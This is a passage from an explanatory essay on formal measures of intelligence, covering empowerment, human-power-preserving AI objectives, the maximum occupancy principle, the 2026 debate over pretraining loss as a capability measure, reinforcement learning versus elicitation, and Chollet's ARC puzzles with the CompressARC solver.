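Another variant, empowerment per joule, accounts for energy use. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) define it in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* as the capacity of the channel from actions to sensors over a fixed period, divided by the agent's expected energy use. A robot with 8 bits of empowerment that used 4 joules would score 2 bits per joule. They warn that scores are comparable only between systems tested in the same way, since a finer sensor or a longer period would change the result.

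### Preserving human power

Some researchers propose that AI systems should maximise people's empowerment instead of their own. Such an assistant would not need to know what a person wants, because it would try to keep many outcomes within their reach. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) support the aim but object that channel capacity has no clear connection with the ability to achieve goals.

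A different measure of power is based on the goals that a person might have. For each goal, the AI estimates the probability that the person would achieve it, discounted for delay. It then squares the discounted probabilities, adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum. Someone who can achieve any one of eight goals with certainty and without delay has 3 bits of power, the same as the channel capacity when a person can reliably choose between eight outcomes.

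The two measures give different values when results are unreliable. Suppose a drinks machine has two levers. One gives tea or coffee at random, and the other gives juice or water at random. The channel capacity is 1 bit, because the drink always reveals which lever the person pulled. But the person can get each of the four drinks with a probability of only 1/2. The squares of these probabilities add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the person has no power. If the levers gave tea and juice for certain, both measures would be 1 bit.

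Heitzig and Potham also use a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes and limited knowledge. Labelling a row of unmarked buttons increases a person's power, because the person can now find the right one, even though the channel capacity is unchanged because the buttons do the same things as before. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), argues that this would give an AI reason to label its controls and to make commitments about how it will respond to commands.

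The AI combines several people's power using a formula that favours equality. With a typical setting, two people with 3 bits each have a combined score of 2, while a person with 5 bits and a person with 1 bit have a combined score of 0.9. Making a powerful person more powerful would therefore raise the score little.

The case for this objective is so far based on axioms and simplified situations, and Heitzig and Potham leave tests of how well it works to a companion paper. The result would also depend on which goals the AI counted. Someone who gains the ability to poison a reservoir can achieve one more goal, and only the other residents' loss of power would count against that gain.

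### The maximum occupancy principle

The maximum occupancy principle makes varied behaviour itself the goal, whereas an agent can have high empowerment without ever using it. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents try to produce the most varied possible stream of actions and states over the long run. Food and safety matter only because a dead agent cannot act. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) calls this an inversion of the traditional picture, in which curiosity evolved to help animals obtain rewards, because here rewards help the animal keep exploring.

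The value of a state s is

V(s) = the expected sum of γᵗ × [α H(action) + β H(next state)],

where H(action) is the entropy of the agent's choice at step t, and H(next state) is the uncertainty about what will follow the chosen action. The weights α and β set the importance of each, and γ is the usual discount factor. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only measure that meets three conditions: taking a rare path counts for more than taking a common one, the measure changes smoothly with probability, and the amounts for successive parts of a path add up.

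The agent finds its best policy with a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of each state in terms of the states that can follow it. In bits, the equation is

V(s) = α log₂ Σ 2^((βH + γV′)/α).

The sum covers the available actions, H is the entropy of the next state after each action, and V′ is the average value of that next state. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to its term in the sum. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the equation has only one solution and that a computer can find it by starting with a guess and applying the equation repeatedly.

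In a simple case, α is 1, β is 0, γ is 0.9 and each action always has the same result. An agent in a room with four actions, all of which keep it there, can generate 2 bits of action entropy per step forever. With discounting, the room's value is 2/(1 − 0.9), or 20 bits. A room with two such actions has a value of 10 bits. At a door between the rooms, discounting these values by one step gives weights of 2¹⁸ and 2⁹ for entering them, so the agent chooses the room with four actions 99.8% of the time.

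Now suppose that every action in the four-action room is fatal. A dead agent can only stay dead, which has no entropy, so death has a value of 0. The fatal room is then worth only the 2 bits from the agent's last choice. The terms become 2¹·⁸ and 2⁹, and the agent chooses the safer room 99.3% of the time. It gives up almost all the variety in its choice of door to have more variety later.

If every state offered the same number of actions and nothing could kill the agent, all states would have the same value and the best policy would be to wander at random. Kappen found the same uniformity in causal path entropy. The agent behaves in interesting ways only because walls, hunger and predators leave it with fewer actions in some states than in others.

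### What the simulated agents did

In one simulation, an agent moved between four rooms with food in the corner of each. Every step used energy, and the agent died when its energy ran out. An agent that maximised occupancy visited all four rooms and wandered freely when it had plenty of energy, but headed straight for food when it was nearly starving. An agent that moved at random soon died, while one rewarded for eating stayed near a single source of food most of the time.

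In another simulation, a mouse shared a grid with a cat, a safe home and one source of food. The mouse learned to lure the cat round an obstacle and then slip away to eat. It went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while a mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise 90% of the time. When the agents had to balance a pole on a cart, the one rewarded for survival held the pole nearly upright, while the one that maximised occupancy kept swinging it from side to side. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk, jump and spin without any reward for moving.

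Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made these comparisons fairer by having the rewarded agents take random actions just often enough for both kinds to survive equally long. The occupancy agents still behaved more variedly, so random actions alone do not explain their variety. Since they were maximising variety, it is more impressive that they found food and escaped from cats without any reward for doing so. But the researchers had to specify that an agent without energy can do nothing, and much of the agents' apparent purpose comes from that rule.

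Empowerment led to different behaviour in the same worlds. An agent that maximised five-step empowerment went to the middle of a room, from which it could reach the most squares, and left only to eat. With the cart, empowerment favoured keeping the pole upright, because small pushes have large and predictable effects in that position. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) found a similar contrast when agents had to visit two opposite corners of a grid to see whether there was food there. The occupancy agents often switched between the corners, while the empowerment agents mostly stayed near one, as did agents based on active inference, a theory in which agents seek preferred states and try to reduce their uncertainty.

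These differences make maximum occupancy a better model of play and restlessness than empowerment, although none of the simulations compares an agent with data from a real animal. Maximum occupancy is a less natural account of skill, since an archer practises for years to make each shot less varied even when survival doesn't depend on it.

Rewarding the entropy of the next state, with weight β, causes a separate problem, because an agent can get this reward from noise. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this by making one of the four rooms move the agent about at random. Raising β drew agents to this room, but agents that looked further ahead spent less time there, because they could not reliably get food. In another simulation, an agent controlled a fence that confined a randomly wandering pet. The fence was open about half the time when β was 0, and nearly all the time when β equalled α.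 Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism. But the agent valued only the unpredictability of the pet's position, so it would have behaved the same way if the pet were a ball rolling at random.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an extreme example. An agent can choose READ, whose result is fully determined by an unknown fact about its world, or NOISE, which is equivalent to a coin toss. Nothing it does afterwards makes any difference. With α and β both equal to 1, the terms in the Bellman equation are 2⁰ for READ and 2¹ for NOISE, so the agent chooses NOISE two-thirds of the time. It would have a reason to read if the fact helped it to survive, but the principle doesn't reward knowledge for its own sake.

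### Entropy as a bonus

Many reinforcement learning systems also value varied actions, but only as an addition to a reward. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent maximises the expected discounted sum of

reward + α H(action).

The weight α determines how much reward the agent will give up for one more bit of variety. Suppose one route to a shop has a reward of 10 and another a reward of 9. With α at 1, the agent takes the better route two-thirds of the time. With α at 0.1, it takes the worse route about once in a thousand trips. The bonus helps the agent learn by making it keep trying alternatives instead of settling too early on one that seems good.

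If the reward is always zero, only the entropy is left, which gives the maximum occupancy principle with β = 0. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained their four-legged robot by running soft actor-critic, a standard maximum-entropy algorithm, without a reward. The two approaches therefore share much of their mathematics but give different accounts of the purpose of behaviour.

Some systems use a slightly different bonus, which falls as the agent's choices depart further from a default policy. If the default is to choose every action equally often, the bonus equals the entropy minus the logarithm of the number of actions. With four equally likely actions this is 2 − 2 = 0 bits, and for a dead agent, which has only one action, it is 0 − 0 = 0. Without a reward, an agent with this bonus has no reason to avoid death and moves at random. Maximum occupancy therefore depends on counting the available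 actions as well as choosing evenly among them.

### Horizons, sensors and useless options

Empowerment depends on how far ahead the agent looks. A prisoner in the middle of a cell three squares wide has a one-step empowerment of 2.32 bits, the same as in an open field. In two steps, the prisoner can reach nine squares in the cell but thirteen in the field. Looking too far ahead can also hide differences between positions. In a maze of a hundred squares, an agent that looks a hundred steps ahead can reach every square from every other, so its empowerment is 6.64 bits everywhere and gives it no reason to move. *Empowerment* calls this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", who were too powerful to find any situation better than another. Maximum occupancy has no fixed horizon, but its discount factor has a similar role, as the noisy room showed.

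The result also depends on which outcomes count as different. In a companion paper to their first, also called *Empowerment*, Klyubin and colleagues consider turning a page with the left hand or the right. The outcomes differ if the agent senses its hands, but not if it senses only the page. An agent that remembered all its actions could tell every sequence apart, so its five-step empowerment on the grid would be 11.6 bits everywhere. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* makes this choice explicit by including a "sensor" that selects which parts of the world the agent tries to control. Designers can use the sensor to direct an agent's behaviour, but they then supply some of the purpose that empowerment was meant to do without.

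Maximum occupancy has a similar weakness in how it counts actions. If a designer splits "step left" into "step left while blinking" and "step left without blinking", every state where the extra action is available becomes more valuable. Empowerment does not change unless the agent can sense its blinks.

Empowerment also takes a lot of computation. An agent with five actions has nearly ten million possible ten-step sequences. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm as unsuitable for a robot that has to decide as it acts. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that no general method exists for continuous quantities such as speed and angle, so researchers sample possible outcomes or assume that actions have linear effects with added Gaussian noise. Maximum occupancy is easier to calculate because the entropies of successive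 steps add up, whereas the empowerment of a whole path is not the sum of its steps. Even so, exact solutions are practical only in small environments.

The most serious objection is that neither measure distinguishes useful options from useless ones. Klyubin and colleagues point out that an animal living in total darkness would gain empowerment from an organ that produced flashes it could see, even if they served no purpose. Song and colleagues note that one good job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several bad ones.

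Supporters can reply that empowerment applies only when all else is equal. *Empowerment* gives the example that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open. Evolution cannot prepare an animal for every situation, so a general preference for being prepared may be a good substitute for calculating its chances of survival. This is a reasonable defence of empowerment as one motive among several, but *Empowerment* concedes that an agent guided only by this motive will not seek a goal that leaves it with few options. Such an agent might never use its corkscrew, because opening a bottle of wine removes the option of keeping it for later.

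## The 2026 dispute over pretraining loss as a measure of intelligence

Researchers have tested empowerment and maximum occupancy mostly in small simulated worlds. Language models provide a much larger test of the compression and reward accounts, because companies train them in two stages that roughly match the two accounts. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, which lowers its loss. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards it for results such as a correct answer or a working program. Outsiders had little evidence about how much each stage contributes until late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published loss figures for successive models.

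### Pachocki's case for loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures on 22 November 2026 (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*). He wanted AI companies to agree on limits that none would cross until people could properly monitor more capable models. Such limits require a measure that every company can track, and he proposed pretraining loss.

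OpenAI measured loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the figures use natural logarithms, so the table also gives them in bits and as perplexity, the equivalent number of equally likely tokens.

| Model | Loss | Bits per token | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
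| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 1.43 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.31 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 1.10 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 1 | About 2 | Unknown, but "transformative" |

In OpenAI's post, Pachocki argues that new and surprising abilities come mainly from better compression, and that reinforcement learning, prompting and other later techniques "elicit" abilities the compressor already has in latent form. His main example is GPT-4, which could already reason productively in steps. This led OpenAI to train later models to do so deliberately.

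These small differences in loss can accompany large differences in ability because loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on a difficult inference, and a better model raises the probability of that token from 1/50 to 1/2. The average loss falls by only 0.03, although the model can now make an inference it almost always missed before. A model could achieve the same reduction by predicting thousands of routine tokens slightly better. The average does not distinguish these cases, which may be why Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

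Pachocki concedes that pretraining loss has weaknesses as a measure of intelligence. Companies use different test text and training data, so their losses are hard to compare. Loss also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Nobody knows the lowest loss that real text allows, so it is unclear how much a given improvement means. A fall from 0.76 to 0.71 would remove half of the avoidable loss if the minimum were 0.66, but only a tenth if the minimum were 0.26.

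The remaining weakness, which matters most for a theory of intelligence, is that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but does not reduce its loss, because the loss test requires an immediate prediction for every token. After "347 × 689 =", the model has to predict the start of the answer immediately, even if it would get the answer right after writing out the working.

### Kaplan's counterexamples

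Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

To show how much this leaves out, Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes the original as a single scale that combines many benchmarks. IT之家 reports the figures for four OpenAI models.

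| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models compress text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also differ little in loss, but they score 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 compresses text better than the other OpenAI models in the table, yet o1 and o3 both score higher. A limit based on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

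The same figures give some support to Pachocki. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without a long stage of reasoning, so comparing them is a fairer test of pretraining than comparing GPT-4.5 with o3. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scores 10 points more. If that ratio held more widely, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 would correspond to a fall in loss of about 0.06, or three-quarters of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. A ratio based on two models is only a rough guide, but it suggests that both stages of training matter.

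Pachocki had already conceded that reasoning raises ability without lowering loss, so Kaplan's examples mainly show the size of the effect. They don't settle whether reinforcement learning gave o3 new abilities or taught it to use those already in its base model (the model after pretraining). But they do show that finished models cannot be ranked by capability using their pretraining loss. If a model's intelligence were equated with its pretraining loss, GPT-4o and o3 would count as equally intelligent, which is very different from how people ordinarily use the word.

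### Why loss fell faster in 2026

METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) two days after Pachocki published OpenAI's figures. METR fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

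The ratio depends on how one fits the trend. METR gives a range of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. A straight line also fits the earlier period poorly, because loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to 0.91, and had only reached 0.902 with o3 two years later.

If loss tracks intelligence, capability scores should also have started rising faster in early 2026. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index shows a break in its trend at that time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that growth in the best score nearly doubled from April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's loss was almost flat during that period.

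In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist adds that the slope of OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that both accelerations may have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic took up later. If so, the comparison would be good evidence that the second stage of training has an effect of its own. But it relies on dating a few changes of slope in sparse, noisy data, and companies change many things at the same time.

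On 5 December, Megan Kinniment and two colleagues at METR suggested a possible explanation for the mismatch. Models may differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use a long series of output tokens. For example, a model that gets each step of a 20-step task right 90% of the time will finish the task without an error only 12% of the time. If it learns to check its work and so gets 99% of the steps right, it will succeed 82% of the time. Its benchmark score would rise sharply even if it predicted ordinary text no better. Such gains could have kept the indices rising while loss was flat, and slower gains later could have hidden the effect of better pretraining.

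Pachocki could also reply that existing tests may miss the most important new abilities. The results in open mathematics give this some support, because an index built from ordinary benchmarks has no obvious way to reward a model for solving a problem that no person has solved. However, Pachocki's claim would become impossible to test if its defenders gave this reply whenever differences in loss did not match differences in capability. They need to list the tests on which better compressors should do better.

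The 2026 fall in loss may have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. Pachocki likewise attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to AI helping to design its successors. On this account, the loss began falling faster because of OpenAI's recent history, and the same change may not appear at other companies. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change was less clear because its loss had kept falling in earlier years.

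### Doubts about the measurement

OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluation set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, but the blogger thezvi doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Because every model predicts the same code, some of the luck in choosing that code cancels out in comparisons between them. A small set could still give too much weight to a few kinds of program that newer models happen to predict well.

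A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could also distort the curve. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi raises the possibility that the published figures do not correct for this. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 225. The loss per token is 0.90 if the tokenizer splits the file into 250 tokens, but 1.00 if it uses longer tokens and produces only 225. An uncorrected change would make the newer models look worse than they are, so part of the long flat stretch might be an artefact. Kaplan's comparisons start with GPT-4o, after the change.

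Microsoft avoided the problem by running its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation set with the same tokenizer. The result was 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed that companies with different tokenizers report bits per byte instead. Huang and colleagues had used a similar measure, bits per character, when they correlated compression with benchmark scores.

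Ord also objects that the evaluation set consists of code. Newer models train on more code than older ones, so they would predict code better even if they had improved at nothing else.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested this objection on 19 reasoning models with public weights and available base models. The models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had between 8 billion and a trillion weights. Ivanov measured the base models' losses on code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection, using text too recent for them to have trained on, and corrected for their different tokenizers. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and switching between them made little difference to the results. The preference for code therefore seems to matter little, at least for these models.

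Ivanov then fitted a formula that predicts each finished model's capability score from its base model's loss and its release date. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. It implies that a model released a year later with the same loss would score 6.9 points higher (margin of error 4.8 to 9.0). The best public models were improving by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that rate remained with loss held constant.

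This is the best available estimate of how much progress is not captured by loss, but it doesn't mean that half of all progress came from reinforcement learning. The release date is a proxy for everything besides loss that improved over time, including longer reasoning and better training examples. Many developers also train public models on answers written by stronger models. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' private models, especially if a limit on loss gave those companies a reason to focus entirely on later training.

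Ivanov also points out that a company could raise a model's loss without making it less capable. If a model gives the letter Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the evaluation text makes its loss infinite, although the model could still do almost everything else. An honest researcher can still use loss to compare ordinary models, but a definition of intelligence should not rank such a model below one that knows nothing.

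### Does reinforcement learning add ability or elicit it?

Raschka describes the elicitation view as the idea that pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets it access that knowledge. Researchers test this by giving a base model many attempts at a problem. If it sometimes succeeds without reinforcement learning, the ability was in some sense already there.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was correct, a measure called pass@k. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and usually overtook them.

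An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen.

| | Chance of solving problem A per attempt | Chance of solving problem B per attempt | Average solved in 1 attempt | Average solved in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning has made the model much more reliable on problem A, but the model no longer produces the unusual approach that occasionally solved problem B. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training methods mostly make a model more likely to produce solutions its base model could already reach, while narrowing the range of solutions it generates.

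They supported this conclusion by measuring code length. The base models assigned high probability to the trained models' written reasoning, so they could already produce such reasoning. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions extended the range of problems it could solve. Such solutions can contain methods that the smaller model would very rarely produce on its own.

One objection is that a model with enough attempts can get the right answer by luck. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common test for these models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems, and found valid solutions to most of them. Their programming results are also hard to explain by luck,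 because a random string of characters almost never passes the tests for a programming problem.

Wen and colleagues (2025) took the objection further in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They counted an attempt as successful only if another language model rated both the reasoning and the answer as correct. By this measure, the model trained with reinforcement learning outperformed its base model on the AIME problems even with many attempts. This suggests that some of the base models' apparent ability in mathematics was lucky guessing, although the result depends on how accurately the other model rated the reasoning.

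*ProRL* (2025), by Liu and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia, argues that earlier experiments stopped training too soon and covered too few subjects. The team trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. Reinforcement learning usually penalises a model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself. This keeps training stable but eventually limits how much the model can change, so the team periodically replaced the reference copy with a recent version of the model.

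On some kinds of puzzle, the starting model failed however many attempts it made, while the trained model succeeded. The improvement was largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests where the starting model was already strong, success over many attempts stayed level or fell, much as Yue and colleagues had found. ProRL is good evidence that longer training can extend a model's abilities, but not that it always does. The starting model had also learned from the written reasoning of a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, so the experiment did not start from a pure compressor.

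AlphaZero had already shown that reinforcement learning can create abilities without human examples. The claim that reinforcement learning only elicits abilities a model already has can therefore apply only to language models and the ways companies have trained them so far. Companies have a practical reason to rely on pretraining, because a reward for success or failure gives at most one bit of information per attempt, and only about 0.01 bits on average if one attempt in a thousand succeeds.

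The distinction between adding and eliciting is also less sharp than it sounds. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any solution. Suppose a base model writes a certain proof once in a million attempts, and reinforcement learning raises this to once in two. The proof's code length falls from about 20 bits to 1 bit. A user who asked the base model for the proof would almost certainly not get it, and would need a way to recognise the one correct attempt among a million. Yet one could still say that training elicited the proof, since its probability was never zero.

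The number of attempts the base model needs is therefore more informative than whether it has the ability at all. If it succeeds once in ten attempts, "elicitation" fairly describes what reinforcement learning does. If it would need a million, reinforcement learning is mainly responsible for finding the solution, even if pretraining supplied every step. Yue and colleagues' experiments suggest that much of the improvement in the models they tested was elicitation in this sense. However, they tested public models with modest amounts of reinforcement learning, so their results do not settle the question for o3 or later systems.

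### Rewarding the prediction of text

The two stages of training can use the same task. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), Dong and colleagues rewarded a model for predicting the next token. The model reads the beginning of a passage, writes out some reasoning and then makes its prediction. It receives a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the real text and 0 otherwise. Any passage can therefore supply rewards without a person marking the answers.

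Dong and colleagues trained a 14-billion-weight model on competition mathematics, skipping tokens that were easy to predict. On the hardest tokens in their test, the original model was right about 20% of the time when predicting immediately, and the new model was right about 24% of the time. The new model also improved more than the original after later ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The gains are modest and come from one model and one subject. Reasoning before every token also takes far more computation than normal pretraining.

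The experiment suggests a way to fix the weakness that Pachocki and Kaplan agree on. A test that let models reason before each prediction could measure skills in o3 that an immediate prediction does not use. It would still test prediction, but on the finished model instead of its base model. Qin and Zhang's score for whole agents takes the same approach.

Such a test would have to use probabilities, however, because the reward in *Reinforcement Pre-Training* does not by itself produce a good compressor. At the weather station where half of all days are sunny, a forecaster who gets a point for each correct guess earns the most points by always saying "sun". But a code that gave sun a probability of 1 would fail on the first cloudy day. A good compressor also needs accurate probabilities for the other kinds of weather.

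## ARC puzzles and the efficiency of learning

Pretraining loss and benchmark scores measure what a finished model can do, regardless of how much training it needed. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the software engineer François Chollet (2019) objected to all such measures because, with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, an engineer can give a system as much skill at a task as the task demands. People treat skill at chess as a sign of intelligence because a strong human player must have learned the game, and could presumably have learned many other things instead. The same inference fails for a chess program, because the intelligence may have belonged to the programmers.

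### A formula for learning efficiency

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Each task contributes

value × skill × difficulty / (priors + experience),

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. The value of a task is how much it matters to whoever is doing the measuring, whereas Legg and Hutter weight environments by their simplicity.

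Difficulty, priors and experience are all measured against S, the shortest program that does well enough in the test. Priors are the share of S that the learner has before training:

priors = [K(S) − K(S | learner)] / K(S).

Here K(S | learner) is the length of the shortest program that outputs S if it can consult the untrained learner for free. Experience is the total of the new, relevant bits that each step of training offers, again divided by K(S). If the learner fails to absorb some of those bits, they count again the next time they appear. Difficulty depends on T, the shortest program that gets everything in training right. It is the share of S that is still missing when T and the untrained learner are both available:

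difficulty = K(S | T, learner) / K(S).

Suppose that S is 1,000 bits long and that three learners all reach the same skill.

| Learner | Priors | Experience | Difficulty | Difficulty / (priors + experience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slow (needs everything twice) | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Well prepared | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The well-prepared learner ranks last because it had the least left to learn. Chollet intends this result, but in ordinary usage a doctor does not become less intelligent with each year of practice. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts learning efficiency as one sign of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole intuitive notion. Chollet wants a useful target for research and does not claim to have found the one true definition.

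The formula uses program length throughout, but a learner earns no credit for compression alone. If the shortest program that fits the training data also passes the test, the task's difficulty is zero and it adds nothing to the score. A learner that always chose the shortest program would therefore score zero, even on the tasks it solved. Chollet uses points on a line to show how a short program can fail. The point −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both but mislabels a third point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

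The example does only limited damage to the case for compression. If the third label had been "false", the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong, and there is no way to tell from two points which label to expect. Solomonoff's predictor would also have given some weight to both programs. But Chollet is right that a learner may need to keep details that its past tasks never required.

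### A puzzle about coloured boxes

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity. As a practical substitute, Chollet published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid, and every cell must be right. The puzzles limit experience by giving few examples, and limit priors by requiring only knowledge that young children have, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea of an object.

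In one puzzle, light blue lines divide each grid into nine boxes. In the completed grids, the corner boxes are black, the middle box is magenta, the top box is red, the bottom blue, the left yellow and the right green. The lines are in different places in each grid, so the solver must notice that colour depends on direction from the centre. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

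A rule like this also shortens the description of a puzzle. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) applies the minimum description length principle to one ARC task and counts the bits before and after finding the rule. Adding the rule lengthened the model from 18 bits to 127, but cut the rest of the description from 12,359 bits to 1,711. The calculation counts the bits for each example ten times. The output grids needed no further bits, because the rule and the input grids determined them.

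### How CompressARC solves a puzzle

Isaac Liao and Albert Gu's *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* describes CompressARC, a solver based on this idea. For each puzzle, CompressARC starts with an untrained neural network and trains it on that puzzle alone.

1. The program feeds random numbers into the network, which outputs a probability for each colour in each cell of every grid, including the missing answer.
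2. It adds up two code lengths. One is the number of bits needed to specify suitable random numbers, measured by how far their distribution departs from pure noise. The other is the number of bits needed to write down the known grids using the network's probabilities. The missing grid adds nothing, so the network may fill it in any way.
3. It adjusts the network's weights and the distribution of the random numbers to reduce the total, and repeats this 2,000 times.
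4. It takes its answer from what the network now produces for the missing grid.

The method works when a short description of the known grids has to include the rule, because the same description then generates the answer. In the puzzle with nine boxes, the network drew the light blue lines in the right places after 50 steps. By 200 steps it was filling the boxes with blobs of colour, and by 350 it had matched the colours to the directions. When Liao and Gu examined the finished network's random inputs, they found that these encoded the positions of the lines and a table linking colours to directions. Nearly everything else in the inputs had fallen to zero information. This is good evidence that compression led the network to the rule in this puzzle.

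CompressARC has 76,000 weights and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report that it takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single consumer graphics card. They also describe the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million weights. A larger specialist model, described in Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), has 75 million weights and took a little over four hours to train and test on one data-centre chip.

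| System | What it learned from | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, a standard image network | The puzzle being solved | 0.75% |
| CompressARC | The puzzle being solved | 20% |
| Brute-force search through rules | Nothing | 40% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | ARC puzzles | 45% |
| Cognizant's model | ARC puzzles | About 76% |
| OpenAI's o3, high setting | Internet-scale data | 87.5% |

The systems were not all tested on the same set of puzzles, so small differences in their results mean little. The large differences show how much a system's skill can increase with extra data.

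### What CompressARC is evidence for

CompressARC solved more than 25 times as many puzzles as the U-Net with the same data, but the two differ in design as well as in what they minimise. Liao and Gu built a great deal of knowledge into CompressARC's network. It treats a puzzle the same way if someone rotates it or swaps its colours, and it has special operations for tasks such as shifting an object by one cell. They used the public training puzzles to help choose this design. In Chollet's terms, CompressARC has little experience but considerable priors. A fairer test of compression would keep the network and remove the penalty on information in the random numbers.

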